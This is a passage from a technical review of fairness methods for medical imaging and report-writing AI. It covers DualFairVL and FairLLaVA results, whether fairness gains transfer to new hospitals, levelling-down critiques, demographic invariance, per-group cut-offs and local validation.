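The first term trains the disease branch to predict the diagnosis, and the second trains the group branch to predict the patient's group. The third keeps the image features of the two branches apart. After training, only the disease branch makes the diagnosis.

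The disease branch may still contain group information even when the branches are kept apart. The separation term gives that branch a different central point for each combination of diagnosis and group, such as ill women and ill men, and does not pull these points together. Xia and colleagues plot the features before and after training, but such plots can miss group information.

They compared DualFairVL with a version of CLIP in which they retrained every parameter, and averaged three runs of each:

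| Data and attribute | AUC | DEOdds | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-GF3300 (glaucoma), race | 84.4 → 86.4 | 9.0 → 7.0 | 6.7 → 4.2 |
| Harvard-GF3300 (glaucoma), sex | 85.7 → 87.4 | 9.9 → 8.4 | 7.4 → 5.5 |
| PAPILA (glaucoma), sex | 86.5 → 89.2 | 17.7 → 2.4 | 8.0 → 5.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | 91.8 → 94.6 | 21.4 → 16.7 | 7.5 → 6.2 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | 92.3 → 95.0 | 20.2 → 18.1 | 5.6 → 4.6 |
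| CheXpert, race | 80.9 → 82.1 | 17.5 → 14.1 | 2.6 → 1.7 |
| CheXpert, sex | 81.2 → 83.0 | 21.1 → 18.3 | 2.3 → 0.9 |

Every result improved, which makes this method more consistent than the others. But the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so it is unclear which improvements exceed the noise. The largest improvement was on PAPILA, which is also the least stable dataset. DEOdds there ranged from 11 to 54 points across the other prompt-based methods in the same comparison. Despite these improvements, DEOdds remained above 14 points on CheXpert and both skin datasets.

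DualFairVL combines image prompts that are the same for every patient with prompts tailored to each one, but it is unclear whether fairness requires both. In tests on data from other sources, the combination had a worse average DEOdds (8.0 points) than shared prompts alone (5.3) or tailored prompts alone (4.5), though it had the highest AUC and the lowest DPD.

### Fairer reports

*FairLLaVA* combines LoRA with a mutual-information penalty for models that write reports. A small classifier learns to predict each patient's age band, race and sex from the language model's internal state. The penalty compares its predictions from the patient's own state with its predictions from other patients' states. With $a_i$ for the group of patient $i$, $h_i$ for the model's internal state and $B$ for the batch size,

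$$
\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log p(a_i\mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\log p(a_i\mid h_j)
$$

Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier assigns a probability of 90% to each patient's real sex. The first term is log 0.9, or −0.11. In the second term, half the comparisons are with patients of the other sex, so it is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20. The penalty is the first term minus the second, about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, both terms are log 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

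The experiments trained on about 400,000 MIMIC-CXR images and tested on 2,500. They used two clinical scores. RadGraph F1 compares the findings in a report and their locations with the radiologist's version, while GREEN uses a language model to assess clinically important errors. LLaVA-Rad is a similar model without a fairness penalty. Gaps are in points, in the order race, age, sex:

| Method | RadGraph F1 | Gaps in RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Gaps in GREEN |
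|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 29.8 | 6.2, 20.0, 2.2 | 35.8 | 8.0, 16.9, 2.3 |
| Reweighting | 20.8 | 5.3, 8.6, 1.1 | 24.4 | 5.5, 14.9, 0.0 |
| Resampling | 25.6 | 7.7, 7.5, 0.6 | 34.6 | 15.3, 16.1, 1.2 |
| FairLLaVA | 28.5 | 3.5, 5.6, 0.5 | 34.3 | 10.0, 12.3, 1.8 |

FairLLaVA narrowed five of the six gaps and slightly lowered quality, but the racial gap in GREEN widened. Reweighting narrowed all six gaps but lowered both scores by about a third. This drop may come from the noise problem in the earlier example, made worse by weighting for three attributes at once. On PadChest, the largest gap was by age, and FairLLaVA narrowed it only slightly, from 31.5 to 30.5 points in GREEN.

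The paper's equity-scaled scores exaggerate the benefit. They divide the overall score by one plus the gap, as equity-scaled AUC does, but measure the gap in points instead of as a proportion, so a gap of one point halves the score. On this scale, FairLLaVA beats LLaVA-Rad in five of the six comparisons in the table. With gaps measured as proportions, it beats LLaVA-Rad only in the comparison of RadGraph F1 by age.

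The gaps are also calculated from some small groups. A breakdown of 2,000 test cases includes only 51 Hispanic patients, 77 Asian patients and 87 patients in the youngest age band. *FairLLaVA* notes in its supplement that the gaps and equity-scaled scores can vary widely when the test set is resampled.

### What the methods need to know about patients

The methods differ in the information they need for training:

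| Method | Patient's group | Diagnosis | Attributes balanced by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust FairCLIP | Yes | No | One |
| Akash and colleagues | No | No | None specifically |
| Fair-MoE | Yes | No | One |
| LoRA with the accuracy-gap penalty | Yes | Yes | One |
| DualFairVL | Yes | Yes | One |
| FairLLaVA | Yes | No, but it needs reports | Several |

None of these methods needs the patient's group once the model is in use, which is an advantage over separate cut-offs for each group. If some training records don't list the group, a model could estimate it from the X-rays. *FairLLaVA* reports that an existing model identified sex in MIMIC-CXR with an AUC of 95%, but errors in these estimates could weaken the penalty.

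A hospital that doesn't record race could still train a model with the method of Akash and colleagues, but it could not compare the model's results across racial groups. In their test, the error gap between racial groups grew by half, and they could see this only because the data included race.

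## Do the gains survive in a new hospital, and does anyone lose by them?

A correction that narrows the gaps between groups at one hospital may not narrow them at another, and can widen them. Some corrections close gaps by making diagnosis worse for the better-served group, or for everyone. Two large comparisons found no correction method that clearly beat simpler training for the worst-served group. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers.

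### Corrected in Boston, tested elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues trained 3,456 image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels ("no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The six methods were ordinary training, two that gave more weight to small or badly served groups, two that trained against a discriminator, and one that averaged the model's parameters over time for stability. They then tested the models on CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr and SIIM (a collection for detecting pneumothorax).

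The corrections worked on MIMIC-CXR itself. With ordinary training, underdiagnosis rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 20 points, and some corrected models closed it with about the same overall AUC.

However, "no finding" models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. They also had lower F1 scores. The models may have narrowed the underdiagnosis gap partly by shifting all of one group's scores, which would make that group's probabilities wrong.

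Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a high AUC on the other collections too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For pleural effusion and age, a model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR had a correlation of 0.98 with its gap elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute and below 0.5 in another three, so in half of them a small gap on MIMIC-CXR was a poor guide to the gap elsewhere.

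The researchers split each new gap into the old gap and the change in each group. If $G$ is the underdiagnosis rate for women minus the rate for men, and $\Delta$ is the change in a group's rate after the move, then

$$
G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + \Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}}
$$

One model trained on CheXpert had a gap of only 0.1 points between women's and men's underdiagnosis rates on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Nearly all of that gap came from the move to a new hospital, so removing the original gap would have made almost no difference.

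### Choosing a model before the move

A developer usually has to choose a model without seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. The researchers therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model using only results on MIMIC-CXR. They considered only models whose AUC was close to the best ordinary model's. Then they compared each rule's choice with the model that turned out to be fairest, in 42 combinations of new collection, label and attribute.

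Choosing the model whose embeddings revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps on other datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Lower accuracy from a new classifier trained to predict the group meant that the embeddings revealed less. Among the training methods, DANN, which uses a discriminator, had the smallest gaps on other datasets on average.

The published P values, such as 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison between the two rules, overstate the certainty of these findings, probably for the same reason as in the comparison of CheXzero with radiologists. If the test ranked 1,000 resamples for each rule or training method, the better rule would have won in about 76% of pairs of resamples, and DANN would have beaten ordinary training in about 80%.

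### Why fairness can fail to transfer

A gap between groups depends on the patients as well as the model. In the earlier example of X-ray views, a model detected 81% of ill patients in one group and 72% in the other because more of the first group had portable X-rays. The gap would disappear at a hospital where both groups had the same share of portable X-rays.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a fairness gap should be the same at two hospitals. The equalized odds gap should not change if, within each group, ill patients produce the same mix of images at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. This holds even if the groups differ in size between the hospitals and the disease is more common at one of them. For the demographic parity difference (DPD) to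 stay the same, the overall mix of images within each group must not change, which normally rules out a change in disease rates.

Moving a model to a new hospital often changes the data in several ways at once. Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that recognises 26 skin conditions and was trained on 12,024 cases from two American states. On American test cases, its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older. The mix of conditions differed even among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even among those who also had the same condition. Correcting for any one of these differences would have left the others in place.

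In a second test, a correction that narrowed the gaps between age groups in some units of a hospital widened them in others. The researchers used intensive-care records from Boston, not images, to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on patients in general units, then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. In those units, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, it rose from about 7 points to 11.4, and the equalized odds gap rose from 5 points to 16.

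The tests of vision-language models described so far are small. AdFair-CLIP's improvement shrank when its encoders had trained on another hospital's data, and FairEnc's smaller gaps on the Egyptian eye photographs came with a lower AUC. *FairMedFM* (2024), a set of fairness tests for 20 foundation models on 17 medical imaging datasets, described this area of research as "still in its infancy".

### Do corrections beat simpler training?

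Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine ways of making chest X-ray classifiers fairer, using MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One of the simplest, data balancing, shows the model equal numbers of images from each group. None of the more elaborate methods beat it on any measure for the worst-served group.

The researchers gradually increased the weight of the fairness penalty in three methods that aim at equalized odds. With enough weight, the gaps in error rates between racial groups closed. But AUC fell considerably, calibration worsened, and every gain in identifying ill patients came with a loss in identifying healthy ones, or vice versa.

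In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models with 11 methods on ten datasets, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of skin and eyes. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. This was true for new images from the same source and, in tests on chest X-rays and brain MRI, for images from a different source. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on images from the same source but below it on images from a different one.

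The test could have missed a moderate benefit. With 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, the difference between two of the 11 methods is significant only if their average ranks are at least about 3.4 places apart. SWAD, which averages a model's parameters over many training steps, ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUC. It needs no information about patients' groups and was not designed for fairness.

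The method of choosing between finished models made a clearer difference. Developers often keep the version with the best overall AUC. Zong and colleagues instead ruled out any version if another did better for at least one group and no worse for the others, then chose the remaining version with the highest worst-group AUC. This significantly improved the worst-group AUC of ordinary models, with no significant loss overall. A hospital comparing several products could use the same rule without retraining them.

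Differences in method and aim may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of the corrections on MIMIC-CXR in the 2024 study. That study searched a large set of models for those with both a small gap and a high AUC, whereas Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues raised the penalty until the gap disappeared. The aims also differ because shifting one group's scores is enough to close a gap in underdiagnosis, while raising the worst group's AUC requires the model to get better at recognising disease.

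### A closed gap with more missed patients

Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 in each are ill. The original model detects 180 of the ill in group A and 140 in group B. The table compares it with three alternatives:

| Model | Detected in group A | Detected in group B | Gap | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 20 points | 80 |
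| Equal at the lower rate | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 0 points | 120 |
| Equal in between | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 0 points | 100 |
| At least 80% in each group | 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 10 points | 60 |

The two equal models both miss more ill patients than the original, but anyone judging by the gap alone would choose one of them. The last model misses the fewest but still has a gap. If the programme detects the extra 20 patients by lowering the cut-off for group B, and the false-positive rate in that group rises from 10% to 15%, another 40 healthy people will need follow-up tests.

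*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why equality constraints tend to produce models like the third one. A constraint such as equal true-positive rates does not specify how high the rate should be. A developer who wants the most accurate model that satisfies it will change the diagnoses the model is least sure about, because changing these reduces accuracy least. The model then detects some ill patients it had missed in the worse-served group, but misses some it had detected in the better-served group.

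They object that the second change helps nobody. A hospital does not have a fixed number of correct diagnoses to share out, so missing a cancer in a white patient does not help a Black patient. They compare this with cases from equality law. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but Black residents gained nothing, and the closure expressed contempt for them.

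Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum, such as a true-positive rate of at least 80% in every group. Under that rule, making one group worse off is acceptable only if necessary to help another. They accept a few exceptions, such as a developer withholding a good model from everyone until it also works acceptably for the worst-served group, which puts commercial pressure on the company to improve it.

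Published results often hide levelling down because they give the gap between groups but not each group's performance. The replication of FairCLIP did report performance by group, and with the smaller model, FairCLIP's AUC was lower than plain CLIP's in every group.

### The case for equal error rates

Ill patients can reasonably expect the same chance of detection whatever their race. Equal true-positive rates meet that expectation, but other criteria may not. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the model's probabilities were correct in both groups, yet it missed 10% of ill patients in one and 40% in the other.

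A minimum standard also allows gaps to grow. Suppose a new model raises the true-positive rate from 80% to 81% for Black patients and from 90% to 98% for white patients. Both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 10 points to 17. If Black patients already get their diagnoses later, the new model could widen the difference in health between the groups. Zong and colleagues say that whether such a model is fairer depends on its use. They favour the highest worst-group performance for diagnosis, and smaller gaps for allocating scarce resources such as intensive-care beds.

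Screening can also partly involve sharing limited care. If a clinic has 200 specialist appointments a month for everyone the model flags as ill, false alarms in one group delay treatment for ill patients in the other. Reducing those false alarms then helps the ill patients in the second group, even if the model also misses a few more ill patients in the first.

These are good reasons to investigate a gap between groups and, when two models detect disease about equally well, to prefer the one with the smaller gap. They are much weaker reasons to accept a model that misses more sick patients in every group.

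### Should a model ignore demographics?

AdFair-CLIP and FairEnc try to remove demographic information from the encoders, and results from MIMIC-CXR suggest that models that encode less of this information stay fairer at other hospitals. But Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue against requiring that a model contain no demographic information.

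If a model's features reveal nothing about a patient's group, its diagnoses can't either, so it must diagnose illness in the same share of each group. Its DPD is then zero, and as shown earlier, it must make mistakes when disease rates differ. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the error rates of two groups must then add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. Even perfect diagnoses reveal something about a patient's group when disease rates differ, and they reveal more as the number of diseases grows.

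A weaker requirement is to hide the group separately among ill patients and among healthy ones, which allows disease rates to differ and guarantees equal error rates. But it can also make a model treat equally ill patients differently. Suppose the ill patients in group A have severities of 1, 2 and 3, and those in group B have severities of 2, 3 and 4. A model could hide the group by giving the mildest case in each group the same features, and doing the same for the middle and most severe cases. A patient with severity 2 would then be treated as the middle case in group A but the mildest in group B, so their score would depend on their group. A model can have equal error rates without matching patients this way, because it only needs the same share of ill patients, and the same share of healthy ones, to fall above the cut-off in each group.

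Petersen and colleagues add that demographic information can be useful. A model might learn, on a continuous scale, the aspects of body build that affect how a disease looks, which could work better for a patient of mixed race than the category on a form. They admit that this is an idealised picture of what models learn.

Hiding the group from the model makes more sense when the group is only a shortcut, for instance when disease rates in the training data reflect who could get an appointment. In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B were ill at the first hospital, so the model called patients with doubtful X-rays ill in group A and healthy in group B. If the groups are the same size, 78% of its diagnoses are correct. A model that ignores the group and calls every patient with a doubtful X-ray ill is correct 75% of the time. If both models move to a hospital where 40% of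 group A and 60% of group B are ill, the first model's accuracy falls to 72%, while the second model's stays at 75%.

Petersen and colleagues and the 2024 study disagree less than they seem to. Petersen and colleagues object to removing all demographic information, but accept that a milder penalty might help if it only discourages a model from encoding more than it needs. The 2024 study chose among models that were already accurate and did not require their embeddings to be free of demographic information. Its researchers also say that a model should not ignore an attribute that is a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer.

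A hospital should not reject a model just because another classifier can recognise sex or race from its embeddings. If two models are equally accurate and the hospital has no labelled data from its own patients, it is reasonable to choose the model whose embeddings contain less information about sex or race. If the hospital has such data, the models' results on those patients are better evidence.

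### A separate cut-off for each group

A hospital can also use the patient's group openly, by setting a different cut-off for each group without changing the model. In the first example of how AUC can hide underdiagnosis, every score in the second group was 0.2 lower, and a shared cut-off of 0.55 missed two of its three ill patients. With a cut-off of 0.35 for that group, the model would find all three with no false alarms.

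Mittelstadt and colleagues use this technique to enforce their minimum rates. They lower the cut-off for any group below the minimum and leave the other cut-offs unchanged. In a test on census data, they raised the share of women who received a positive decision until it matched the share for men, without changing the decisions for men.

Changing a model's cut-off can't make it better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. In the glaucoma data, the AUC was lower for women than for men. Lowering the cut-off for women would find more cases, but it would also raise more false alarms.

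Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues raise another problem with using a different cut-off for each group. Clinical guidelines often recommend treatment above a certain level of risk. If the cut-off is 10% for one group and 20% for another, two patients with the same 15% risk will get different care. Separate cut-offs at least make this difference visible, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training for equalized odds can have the same effect, by distorting the model's probabilities and so changing the real level of risk at which it classifies someone as ill.

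The objection no longer applies when the scores are wrong for one group. If a score of 0.35 in the second group means the same real risk as 0.55 in the first, separate cut-offs at those scores treat patients with the same risk the same way. A hospital can check for this by measuring calibration in each group.

Petersen and colleagues also object to sorting patients by social categories that only roughly match the physical differences relevant to a diagnosis. Cut-offs that suit one hospital may not suit another. The adjustment that backfired in the Boston heart units also changed a finished model's predictions and was fitted on different patients.

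### Testing on the hospital's own patients

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly call healthy) on data from outside the place where they were developed. Their sensitivity (the share of sick patients they correctly call sick) stayed above 85% in most of these tests. A hospital that counted only missed patients could therefore overlook a large rise in false alarms. The review calls local testing essential before clinical use.

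For a useful local test, a hospital needs recent patients who resemble those it will use the model on, with diagnoses from a source more reliable than old report labels. It should run the model exactly as it plans to use it. For zero-shot classification, that means using the same text prompts and cut-off, since both can change the error rates. If a vendor offers a model with a fairness correction, the hospital should ask for the uncorrected version too and test both on the same patients. For each group, it needs the number of ill patients, missed cases and false alarms, as well as the AUC and calibration.

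The number of ill patients in each group limits what the test can show. If a model detects about 80% of cases, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 ill patients. If 10% of the group have the disease, that means testing about 2,500 people. An estimate to within 10 points takes about 60 ill patients. A hospital with fewer than that could pool results with similar hospitals. It should not treat the lack of a statistically significant gap between groups as proof that the model is fair.

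The right response depends on the pattern of results:

| Result of the local test | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Similar AUCs but unequal error rates | Check calibration, then consider separate cut-offs by X-ray view or by group |
| A lower AUC in one group | Check the labels and compare patients with equally severe disease; if the gap remains, look for a better model or more training data |
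| The correction narrows the gap but lowers AUC in every group | Use the uncorrected model |
| The correction helps every group but widens the gap | Use the corrected model for diagnosis, with more caution if follow-up appointments are scarce |

One test is not enough, because scanners, patients and referral habits change. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends continuous monitoring of accuracy and patient outcomes in each group. It also notes that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate such models on outside data. Monitoring has to include patients whom the model classifies as healthy. Follow-up tests reveal false alarms, but a patient whose disease is missed goes home and may not appear in the hospital's records again until it is worse. To estimate underdiagnosis, someone has to re-examine a random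 sample of negative results from each group.
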